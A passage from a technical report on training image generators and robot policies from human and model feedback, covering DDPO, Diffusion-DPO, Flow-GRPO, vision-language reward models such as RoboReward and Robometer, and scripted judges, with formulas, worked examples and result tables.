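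A model trained on this feedback predicted plausibility scores that correlated at 0.69 with the judges' scores, where 1 would be perfect. PickScore's correlation was 0.01. The comparison favours the new model because it was trained on ratings of the same kind, but a gap this wide suggests that simple choices carry little information about distorted hands. If nine pictures in ten have a fault, both pictures in a pair usually do, and the user chooses for some other reason. The new model was worse at finding misread words, catching only about a third of those the judges had selected.

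Liang and colleagues used the predicted scores to improve Muse, a generator that fills in masked parts of a picture instead of removing noise. Muse made eight pictures for each of 12,564 prompts, and they trained it further on the best picture for each prompt if its plausibility score was high enough. Six people then compared the old and new versions on 100 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They found the new version's picture more plausible in 51.8% of comparisons, less plausible in 16.8%, and about the same in the rest. A program can also use the marked areas to erase just the faulty hand and have Muse paint that region again.

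### Reinforcing what the reward model likes

Reinforcement learning makes high-reward outputs more probable, so it has to know how probable each output was. Nobody can compute this for a finished picture from a diffusion model, because countless sequences of noisy pictures could have led to it. DDPO, the method of Black and colleagues, avoids the problem by treating each denoising step as an action. The situation is the current noisy picture, the prompt and the step number, and the action is the slightly cleaner picture that comes next. In the usual sampler, that picture is the network's prediction $\mu_\theta$ plus a little random noise of known size $\sigma_t$:

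$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\,\sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

This is a bell curve, so the probability of each step is easy to compute. The reward $r$ arrives only at the end, when the picture is finished, and the algorithm adjusts the network in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(x_0,c)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

For example, the network may predict a brightness of 0.50 for some pixel, and the random noise may turn this into 0.58. Training then moves the prediction towards 0.58 if the finished picture gets a positive reward, and away from it if the reward is negative. Every step of one picture gets the same credit, whether or not it helped, so the network needs many pictures to learn which steps matter.

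Black and colleagues used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator, on prompts naming 45 common animals. The reward came from a model that had learned to predict beauty from 176,000 human ratings. DDPO reached higher scores than methods that give high-scoring pictures more weight in ordinary training, and it did so by turning lifelike animals into artistic drawings. The pictures that people had rated highest were mostly artworks, so the generator had learned the raters' taste correctly, but its drawings would not suit a user who wants a photograph of a fox.

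DDPO needs only the value of the reward. But because a reward model is itself a network, a program can also calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score, and pass this back to the generator. Xu and colleagues did this with a method called ReFL. They found that after 30 of 40 denoising steps, the reward model's scores already separated good pictures from bad ones. ReFL therefore stops at a random late step, uses the generator to predict the finished picture directly, and adjusts the generator to raise the prediction's score.

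They compared ReFL with three other ways of using the same reward model. For each method, people ranked its pictures against those of the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | Win rate, 466 prompts from users | Win rate, 90 difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| Labelling bad training pictures as "weird" | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| Weighting pictures by their score | 39.5% | 43.3% |
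| Training on the generator's own best pictures, one round | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| The same, three rounds | 21.0% | 26.2% |

A win rate of 58.8% is a modest improvement, smaller than the one Kirstain and colleagues got by selecting from many pictures. The last rows show that a generator can get worse when it trains repeatedly on its own best pictures. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

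### Training directly on comparisons

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models. The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring picture $x^w$ to picture $x^l$ for a prompt $c$ is

$$P(x^w \succ x^l)=\sigma\big(r(c,x^w)-r(c,x^l)\big)$$

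where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the reward $r$ were known, the aim would be to find a generator $p$ that earns a high reward without moving too far from the original generator $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_p\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[\,r(c,x)-\beta\ln\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}\Big]$$

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two generators differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the generators are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

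To find the best generator, define

$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}}{Z(c)}$$

where $Z(c)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting $r=\beta\ln(p^*/p_{\text{ref}})+\beta\ln Z$ into the objective gives

$$\beta\ln Z(c)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $p=p^*$, so $p^*$ is the best generator. It makes each picture more or less often than the original did, depending on the reward. If the original makes only two pictures, equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0, the best generator makes the better one 73% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 88% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.5.

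Now put the same expression for $r$ into the Bradley-Terry model. Both pictures answer the same prompt, so $\beta\ln Z(c)$ appears in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

$$P(x^w \succ x^l)=\sigma\Big(\beta\ln\frac{p^*(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\beta\ln\frac{p^*(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\Big)$$

The reward has disappeared. The only unknown left is the generator, so training can fit a generator $p_\theta$ to people's choices exactly as it would fit a reward model:

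$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\Big)$$

Suppose the tuned generator is twice as likely as the original to make the preferred picture and half as likely to make the other. If $\beta = 1$, the formula predicts that people choose the preferred picture with probability $\sigma(\ln 4)$, or 80%.

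For a diffusion model, these probabilities of finished pictures are the ones that nobody can compute. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, explain how Diffusion-DPO gets round this. It replaces the loss for a whole sequence of steps with an upper bound that needs only one random step at a time. Instead of working out which noisy pictures led to the finished one, it adds noise to the finished one. Since each step is a bell curve, the logarithm of its probability depends on a squared distance, which comes down to the error in predicting the noise. Let $e^w_\theta$ be the tuned network's squared error on the preferred picture and $e^w_{\text{ref}}$ the original's, and likewise for the other picture. The loss is then

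$$L=-\mathbb{E}\ln\sigma\Big(-\beta T\omega_t\big[(e^w_\theta-e^w_{\text{ref}})-(e^l_\theta-e^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

where $\omega_t$ is a weight for the noise level. In practice, each round of training has four steps:

1. Take a pair of pictures that somebody has compared, and choose a noise level at random.
2. Add noise of that level to both pictures.
3. Have the network and a frozen copy of the original predict the noise in each.
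4. Adjust the network so that, relative to the frozen copy, it gets better at the preferred picture and worse at the other.

If the frozen copy's error is 0.20 on both pictures, and the tuned network's error is 0.19 on the preferred picture and 0.22 on the other, the bracket is −0.03. With $\beta T\omega_t$ at 50, the predicted probability of the human choice is $\sigma(1.5)$, or 82%.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two pictures' errors, so it can fall even as the network becomes worse at making the kind of picture people chose. For example, if the errors rise to 0.21 on the preferred picture and 0.25 on the other, the bracket is −0.04 and the loss is even lower. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) describes this problem and a correction that limits each update so that, to a close approximation, the error on the preferred picture does not rise. A picture may also win because it is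 beautiful although it matches the prompt less well, and training on that single choice then reinforces the poor match along with the beauty. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) tries to resolve this conflict.

Diffusion-DPO is convenient because the generator doesn't have to make any pictures during training and can learn from choices people made long before. But the pictures in Pick-a-Pic come from older generators, so no judge sees the new faults that training introduces. The Pong player whose judges saw only early clips had the same weakness. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3 was tuned with Diffusion-DPO, and its faster version, SD3-Turbo, also builds on models tuned this way.

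### Flow-based generators

By 2025, many leading image and video generators used flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version. It mixes a picture $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ along a straight line, $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$, and trains a network to predict the direction from picture to noise, $v=x_1-x_0$. To make a picture, the program starts from noise and follows the predicted direction backwards.

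This takes fewer steps than diffusion, but once the starting noise is fixed, nothing is left to chance, which leaves little room for the trial and error of reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at each step during training:

$$dx=\Big(v-\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\ln p_t(x)\Big)dt+\sigma_t\,dw$$

The last term is the noise. The middle term pulls the picture back towards what is probable at that stage, just strongly enough to offset the noise, so the overall mix of pictures stays the same. With too little noise, the reward rose slowly, and with too much, the pictures were too poor to earn any reward.

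The system makes a group of pictures for one prompt and scores each against the others:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If four pictures receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their values of $A$ are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Training makes the steps behind the last two pictures more likely and those behind the first two less likely. A KL penalty keeps the generator close to the original. Training uses 10 steps per picture instead of the usual 40, which makes it more than four times as fast. The pictures are rougher, but good enough to rank.

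Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three rewards. They also measured picture quality with an automatic score, which was 4.07 before tuning:

| Reward | Before | After | After, without penalty | Quality | Quality without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right objects, number, colour and position | 63% | 95% | 95% | 4.01 | 2.77 |
| Correct lettering on signs | 59% | 92% | 93% | 4.06 | 3.66 |
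| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 23.41 | 4.22 | 4.16 |

The penalty barely reduced the reward and prevented most of the damage to quality. With PickScore, training without the penalty also made the pictures for a prompt nearly identical, whatever noise they started from, and the quality score did not reflect this.

Only the PickScore row concerns human preference. If these scores are on the scale on which Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore, a rise of 1.59 means that PickScore predicts people would choose the new picture about 83% of the time. But PickScore also supplied the reward, so this prediction is weaker evidence than the smaller win rates that ReFL and Muse achieved when people judged the pictures.

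According to *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025), the later method Flow-GRPO and the similar DanceGRPO combine DDPO's treatment of steps as actions with scoring relative to a group. Both give every step of a picture the same credit. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes training on chunks of steps instead. *OP-GRPO* (2026) reduces the computation needed to make new pictures for training by also learning from earlier ones, with a correction for how much the generator has changed since. Other methods don't use step probabilities and give high-scoring outputs more weight, according to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

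Video generators use the same techniques, but they are harder to judge and to train. Every frame of a clip can look right while a person's legs pass through each other, so a reward model has to assess motion as well as appearance and the match to the prompt. Liu and colleagues expect trade-offs between realism, smoothness and coherence, and note that generating videos takes far more computation than generating images. Early work on video produced Flow-DPO, a version of Diffusion-DPO for flow-based generators. *NoisEasier* (2026) still describes a shortage of reward models suited to video. Its system leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the starting noise of each video to raise the video's score.

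### Vision tasks that a program can score

Two of the three rewards in the Flow-GRPO experiments required no human judgement, because a program can count the giraffes in a picture or compare the lettering on a sign with the prompt. *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* (Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2023) applied reinforcement learning to a group of tasks like this.

In object detection, for example, a model draws a box around each object in a photograph. People have already drawn the correct boxes, and a standard score depends on how many the model matches closely enough. Ordinary training needs the slope of the score, which is zero almost everywhere because a tiny change to the network usually leaves the number of matches the same and only occasionally changes it by one. Reinforcement learning can use the score without its slope.

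Pinto and colleagues first trained a model to imitate the correct boxes. They then had it produce two sets of boxes for each photograph and calculated the difference in reward, $R_1-R_2$. Training made the first set more likely if its reward was higher and less likely if its reward was lower. The reward for finding objects was the number of matched objects minus 0.3 for every duplicate box. If the first set matches seven objects with one duplicate and the second matches five with none, the difference is 6.7 − 5 = 1.7.

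Tuning with this kind of reward raised the model's average precision, the standard measure of detection, from 39.2% to 54.3%. An earlier model of the same size, which relied on many hand-made tricks, had reached 47.1%. The score for dividing a whole scene into labelled regions rose from 43.1% to 46.1%. Nobody judged any output during training. These tasks fall outside the class this report covers because people can supply the correct answers for each photograph in advance, and a program can measure how close the model comes to them.

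The same researchers also tuned a model that colours black-and-white photographs, a task with no single right answer. They wrote a reward for colourfulness by hand, multiplying the share of vividly coloured pixels by a measure of how evenly the colours were spread over seven hues. After 1,000 training steps, the share of vivid pixels had risen from 46% to 97%, and the sample pictures were less drab. But the formula doesn't depend on what the photograph shows, so a picture with all seven hues in equal amounts would get the highest score even if faces were green and the sky was orange.

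## Models that stand in for the human judge

People had to label every attempt that the fleet of 96 robots made. When people can describe a goal in words, as they can for packing a phone, a vision-language model may also be able to recognise when it has been met. Such a model takes images or video and text, and answers in text. Unlike the language models that write reward code, it can judge what a camera shows without a list of object positions. Many copies can also run at once, which would remove most of the work of human judgement if their answers were accurate enough to train on.

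### Matching a picture to a description

The simplest model judge measures how well a picture matches a phrase such as "an open drawer". CLIP, a network that learned from captioned pictures, turns the camera image into a list of numbers $u$ and the phrase into a list $v$. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is highest when they point in the same direction:

$$r = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

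This requires no labels for the task, but the reward is rough. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes such rewards as noisy, inconsistent and heavily dependent on how the task is worded. According to *Yuheng* (2026), rewards based on distances between such lists also get worse when the camera angle, the lighting or the robot changes. A drawer open by 2 cm may match the phrase about as well as one open by 10 cm, although a robot learning to pull needs a reward that shows which is better.

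### Comparing two pictures

Models, like people, seem better at comparing than at scoring. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces the human judge in the PEBBLE training loop with a vision-language model. A person describes the goal in a sentence. The system then draws two images at random from the robot's practice and asks the model to describe how well each one achieves the goal. It gives the model this description and asks which image is better. If the model reports no clear difference, the system discards the pair.

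The researchers tested this on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, folding a cloth and straightening a rope. The method beat CLIP scores on all of them, and CLIP solved only the easiest, balancing a pole on a cart. It also beat a version in which the same vision-language model scored each image from 0 to 1. On the drawer task, the reward model trained on those scores learned to predict 0 all the time, probably because most of the scores were 0. On every task except cloth folding, the vision-language model's comparisons worked at least as well as scripted answers based on the true reward.

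The model gave more right answers than wrong ones on every task, and its accuracy generally rose with the difference in progress between the two images. Asking for a description first helped on three of the four tasks where the researchers tested it.

When the task was to sweep a cube into a hole, the model's comparisons led to better results than the benchmark's hand-written reward, which also gave credit for grasping the cube, although a robot can push it in. But the goal description, "minimize the distance between the cube and the hole", was almost a formula. A person had already worked out that distance was what mattered, and the model estimated it from pictures. For three tasks, the researchers also made the robot invisible in the images to focus the model's comparisons on the objects. Because it compared single images, this version could not judge movement.

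### Scoring progress through a video

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that compute a reward from video, based on whether the robot is getting closer to the goal, standing still or undoing its earlier work. Some use a general vision-language model without further training. GVL, for example, gives the model the frames of a video in shuffled order and has it estimate how far the task has advanced in each. The shuffling presumably stops the model from just giving later frames higher scores. TOPReward uses the probability that the model assigns to the answer "true" when prompted about whether the robot completes the task.

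*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested GVL and TOPReward on successful videos from robots and scenes new to the models. The scores should have risen steadily, but their correlation with time was only 0.21 for GVL and 0.40 for TOPReward, where 1 would be perfect. Results like these are a reason to train a dedicated reward model.

### Progress scores and success labels

Before building such a model, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested what kind of reward it should predict in *RoboReward*. For three simulated robot-arm tasks, they trained a vision-language model to predict one of three kinds of reward from a video of a whole attempt: success or failure, progress on a continuous scale, or progress on a five-level scale. They then trained policies on the predicted rewards.

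Policies trained on either kind of progress score did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true success signal. Policies trained on the learned success labels did significantly worse. The true signal was also binary, so lack of detail can't fully explain the gap. The model's mistakes probably matter more with success labels. If it labels a near miss as a success, the reward jumps from 0 to 1, whereas on a five-point scale it may only rise from 4 to 5. The researchers chose the five-point scale because people can label more consistently with it than with a continuous one.

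They measured accuracy by the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted score $\hat r_i$ and the correct score $r_i$:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat r_i - r_i|$$

If a model gives three attempts scores of 4, 2 and 5, and the correct scores are 5, 2 and 3, its error is (1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1. Lee and colleagues trained policies with versions of their reward model from different stages of its training. A version's accuracy on new videos correlated with the success of the policy trained with it ($r = 0.83$). The versions ranged from the original model to a fully trained one, so the result is good evidence that a much more accurate judge trains a better policy, but it doesn't show that a small difference in error matters.

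### Making failures out of successes

Large collections of robot videos consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A reward model trained only on these could get every example right by always giving a 5, the score for success. RoboReward therefore creates examples of failure from the successful videos.

One method keeps the video and changes the instruction. Suppose a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. If the instruction had been to put the pepper on the shelf, the same video would show partial progress, because the robot did move the pepper. If the instruction had been to clean the pot, the video would show no progress. GPT-5 mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, describes the video and plans instructions that would deserve scores from 1 to 4. A second model writes the instructions, and GPT-5 mini checks them and rejects inconsistent sets.

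The other way is to keep the instruction and cut the video short. A clip that ends with the pepper in mid-air shows a robot that has not finished. GPT-5 mini checks the scores of these clips too. All the scores follow one rubric, which considers only the final state:

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change that is relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are missing |
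| 4 | Correct except for one minor requirement |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

The researchers added videos from RoboArena, a collection in which robots succeed and fail naturally and people score their progress. They used the resulting 45,072 examples to train two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL, one with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with 8 billion. Without the altered examples, the smaller model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45, although its error on RoboArena's own videos hardly changed. Leaving out only the shortened clips raised the smaller model's error to 1.08.

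For the test set, a person checked every example against the rubric and discarded those with a wrong score, which left 2,831 examples. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on it. Some of the errors were:

| Model | All test videos | RoboArena videos only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
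| Qwen3-VL 8B, before the extra training | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

For comparison, if all five scores were equally common, a program that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2.

GPT-5 mini's second place probably overstates how good it is. It helped create the altered examples and had to approve them, and the person who checked each test example could see the model's reasoning. On RoboArena, where people supplied the original scores, it did slightly worse than the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B.

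### Training real robots with a model judge

Lee and colleagues then used model judges to train a robot arm on two new tasks: moving a toy monkey onto a yellow towel and pulling out a drawer. The arm started with a policy that rarely succeeded and practised for 6,000 steps per task. At the end of each attempt, it received a reward from a person, from RoboReward 8B or from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robotics. The success rates over 20 trials per task were:

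| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The dedicated model greatly improved both policies. The gap between it and the human judge is five trials on one task and two on the other, so the true size of the gap is uncertain. The human judge gave only success-or-failure labels, so the advantage of progress scores in the simulations seems to apply to rewards that a model predicts, not to accurate human labels.

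Some of Gemini Robotics-ER's mistakes would be obvious to anyone watching. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one that opened the drawer. It also gave full marks when the monkey was still hanging above the towel. When the researchers asked it to describe these videos, it named the objects correctly. But it reported a firm grasp and a pull in the video where the gripper missed the handle, apparently filling in what usually happens when a gripper approaches one. Its description of the successful attempt stopped before the drawer opened.

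### Learning from failures without scores

Robometer, which appeared two months after RoboReward, learns from failed attempts that nobody has scored. For a successful video of $T$ frames, the progress label of frame $t$ is simply $t/T$. A failed attempt has no such label, since the robot may have nearly finished before dropping the object. But it is still worse than a success at the same task, and Liang and colleagues used such facts to generate comparisons without asking anyone for more labels:

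- A successful attempt beats a failed one with the same instruction.
- A video of the requested task beats a video of a different task.
- A video that plays forwards beats one that runs partly or wholly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

The model learns to predict progress, success and the winner of each comparison. Its training data contain over a million recordings, some of people and the rest from 21 types of robot.

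To test it, the researchers had it rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same tasks. They scored the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Training on progress labels alone gave 0.31, adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. RoboReward 4B scored 0.50.

Robometer also did better than RoboReward 4B as a reward for a real robot arm. In at most 45 minutes of practice, it raised success on one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward 4B. On a task with two stages, it raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward 4B brought no improvement. RoboReward often gave the top score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which rewarded the mistake and ended the attempt early. The comparison did not include the more accurate RoboReward 8B. People still had to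 reset the scene.

### Newer general models

The general models that Lee and colleagues tested all date from 2025. *FLORA* (2026) reports results for newer ones on the test sets of both RoboReward and Robometer:

| Model | Error on RoboReward's test | $\tau$ on Robometer's test |
|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder, a dedicated reward model | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| RoboReward | 0.67 | 0.47 |
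| Kimi K3 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Robometer | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.00 | 0.57 |

GPT-6 Astra, which had no special training as a judge, beats the dedicated models from early 2026 on both tests. Other recent general models do not, so a newer model is not necessarily a better judge. Both tests use recorded videos, but the correlation that Lee and colleagues found suggests that GPT-6 Astra would also train better policies. The size of the gain is hard to predict from a benchmark.

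*D&A* (2026) has a general model describe a video before scoring it, much as RL-VLM-F does with images. On RoboReward's test, this method had an error of 0.70, compared with 0.92 for asking a model to score the video directly. With GPT-6 Astra, the error was 0.63, but *FLORA* reports 0.55 for the same model, so small differences between papers may reflect how each team ran the test. The method can fail if the description is wrong, as Gemini Robotics-ER's was.

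Public test sets can also become less useful if models train on them. On Robometer's test, describing first did not help Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and *D&A* suggests that this model may have already trained on the test videos.

### Where model judges are unreliable

A model judge can contradict itself by giving attempt A a higher score than attempt B, then choosing B when comparing the two directly. Which attempt a policy learns to prefer would then depend on whether it was trained on the scores or the comparisons. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports such reversals by GPT-5 mini in about one pair in five. On a separate test, GPT-5 mini's scores and comparisons agreed 68% of the time, compared with 57% for RoboReward 4B.

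The comparisons are probably the better guide. On 1,000 examples that people had rated, RoboReward 4B's comparisons had a correlation of 0.49 with the human ratings, and its scores had one of 0.38. The researchers therefore correct the scores to fit the comparisons. They list the attempts from worst to best according to the comparisons and find the new scores $s'_i$ that differ least from the old scores $s_i$ without ever falling along the list:

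$$\min_{s'} \sum_i (s'_i - s_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s'_1 \le s'_2 \le \dots \le s'_m$$

Suppose the old scores in this order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two are the wrong way round, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, rounded up to 3, giving 1, 3, 3 and 5. This removes every reversal from the training data, but a wrong comparison makes a correct score worse. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the corrected data still gave consistent outputs only 72% of the time.

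Accuracy also varies greatly between robots and scenes. RoboReward 8B's error was 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot reaching for and unfolding towels. None of the 22 models had an error below 1 on the towel videos. The sets differ in robot, camera position and task, so the results don't show which of these causes the gap in accuracy. But a model's average error is a poor guide to how well it will judge in a particular laboratory.

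Zhang and colleagues describe further weaknesses of progress models:

- **Time is a poor measure of progress.** If a robot spends the middle 20 seconds of a one-minute video lining up a key, labels based on time rise from one third to two thirds while the key hardly moves. A model trained on them may reward a robot for waiting.
- **Small changes are easy to miss.** Many models see only a few frames (Robometer trains on eight from each video), so they can overlook a slight slip or a loose grip. Liang and colleagues add that their model can't sense contact forces.
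- **Models forget what happened earlier.** When a robot has to pick up several similar objects, the second pick looks almost the same as the first, although the task is further along.
- **Large models are slow.** A robot can't easily wait for one at every step of its movement. Zhang and colleagues suggest a small model for frequent scores and a large one for important or uncertain moments.

They also point out that a policy can improve even if its reward does not track progress accurately. A robot's success rate is therefore not enough to show that the judge is right.

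One way to avoid unstable scores is to give the model a narrower task. *ReCoVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to identify what went wrong, and a program uses that diagnosis to choose among reward terms that people wrote in advance.

### What people still do

People still decide what counts as good. Under RoboReward's instructions, failing to let go of an object can count as a minor fault, so a robot that places a toy correctly but keeps hold of it can score 4. A warehouse might call that a failure. The rubric also covers only the final state, so a robot can get full marks for a clumsy movement. To train a graceful backflip or a neat peel, somebody would have to describe grace or neatness to the judging model, or show it examples that a person has judged.

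Most goals in these tests, such as opening a drawer, were much easier to put into words. When Liang and colleagues used Robometer to detect failures in seven tasks, its F1 score was 0.94 for moving a banana but only 0.58 for folding a towel, the lowest of the seven. The scores for single tasks are rough because there were 100 attempts across all seven. Still, the evidence that models can replace people is stronger for judging whether a robot finished a task than for judging how well it performed.

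People also have to check the judge, preferably on videos from the robot and camera it will be used with. The Robometer team watched ten recordings from each source and found that some operators had kept recording after the task was finished, which would have made the progress labels wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn that such spot checks can miss systematic errors. A policy that learns to exploit a judge's mistakes will produce videos unlike those in the original check, so people need to repeat the check during training.

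A person has to decide the cases that the model gets wrong or can't judge, for example because the robot's arm hides the object. Zhang and colleagues want tests of whether models recognise such cases, since a judge that always gives a confident score can be unsafe. A system could send people the attempts that the model is unsure about and those where its scores and comparisons disagree. If these were one attempt in twenty, people would still have to judge about 490 of the nearly 10,000 attempts that the fleet of 96 robots made in a day.

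## Measuring success when a task has no score

Researchers have three ways to measure whether training achieved a goal that no formula captures. They can test a method on a task that does have a score and hide that score from the learner, hold a contest in which people compare the results, or have people rate finished work against a written rubric.

### Scripted judges

Christiano and colleagues measured most of their 2017 results by a reward hidden from the agent, and often had a program use that reward to judge comparisons in place of a person. The program answers instantly and for free, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times.

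A program that always picks the higher total is a better judge than any person. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore gave scripted judges human-like errors. Their noisy judge prefers clip 1 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(R_1-R_2)}}, \qquad R=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the hidden reward at step $t$ of a clip with $H$ steps. If $\beta$ is 0, the judge answers at random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes to pick the higher total every time. The benchmark has a perfect judge and five flawed ones:

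- One is noisy, with $\beta = 1$, and errs mostly when the two totals are close.
- One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is.
- One is short-sighted, with $\gamma = 0.9$, so it gives more weight to the end of a clip.
- One calls a tie when the totals are close.
- One skips the question when both clips are bad.

If a robot walks well for five steps of a ten-step clip, earning 1 for each, and stumbles for the other five, earning 0, the clip's true total is 5 regardless of the order. The short-sighted judge values the clip at 4.1 if the good steps come last and 2.4 if they come first.

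The threshold for a tie depends on how good the policy is. *RIME* (2024), which reuses these judges, sets it at a tenth of the current policy's average total reward over a clip of the same length. If that average is 25, the judge calls a tie when the totals differ by less than 2.5.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per setting. They divided each result by what the same kind of learning algorithm earned with the true reward. Both methods did fairly well with judges whose answers were all correct, including those who called ties or skipped questions. On the four-legged robot, the judges who called ties or skipped questions were more useful than the perfect one. But both methods often did badly when some answers were wrong. Earlier tests with perfect scripted judges therefore probably made the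 methods look more reliable than they would be with people.

Adding errors to a scripted judge's answers does not make them reflect what people want. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that people and scripted judges often disagreed. In a maze, for example, people took into account which way a robot was heading, but the script did not. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one of the methods tested did much worse with scripted answers than with human ones.

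Luu and colleagues made a more recent check in 2026, using their method for spreading about ten comparisons over many recorded clips. They trained policies on seven datasets with scripted answers and again with human ones. They also trained policies with every reward set to zero, which shows how much a policy can learn from the recordings alone. The results are scores for hopping and walking, where 100 is about expert level, and success rates in per cent for the robot arm:

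| Dataset | All rewards zero | Scripted judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, half expert recordings | 53.6 | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walking, recordings of a half-trained policy's practice | 19.4 | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walking, half expert recordings | 100.7 | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Opening a door | 59.6 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 61.0 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Sliding a plate | 38.4 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
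| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 46.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 54.2 | 78.6 | 75.5 |

The average was only three points lower with human judges than with the script, and the two walking datasets account for the whole difference. On the other five datasets, the averages were 75.2 with the script and 75.6 with people. The 17-point gap on the walking dataset with expert recordings is well outside the variation between training runs, but the 7-point gap on the other walking dataset could be chance.

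The zero-reward column shows how well a policy scores without any judgements. On the walking dataset with expert recordings, it scored 100.7, because the algorithm stays close to the recorded actions and half of them are an expert's. A score of 108 on that dataset is therefore little evidence of the judge's quality, and the rewards learned from people lowered the score. Across all seven datasets, the script's judgements added about 24 points over training without reward, and people's judgements added about 21.

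The check also leaves out an eighth dataset, on hopping, where every method had failed with scripted answers, even large numbers of them. Luu and colleagues had used human answers for it from the start. A scripted judge can therefore make a method look either better or worse than it would with human answers.

### The Hopper that stands still

The hopping and walking scores in that table come from the hidden reward. If people had asked for a gait they liked better, and got it, the score could still have fallen. Whether a hidden reward is a good measure even of its own task is also doubtful, and Hopper is the standard example. According to the documentation for Gymnasium's *Hopper*, a widely used version of the simulation, the robot's reward at each step is

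$$r = 1 + v - 0.001\,\|a\|^2$$

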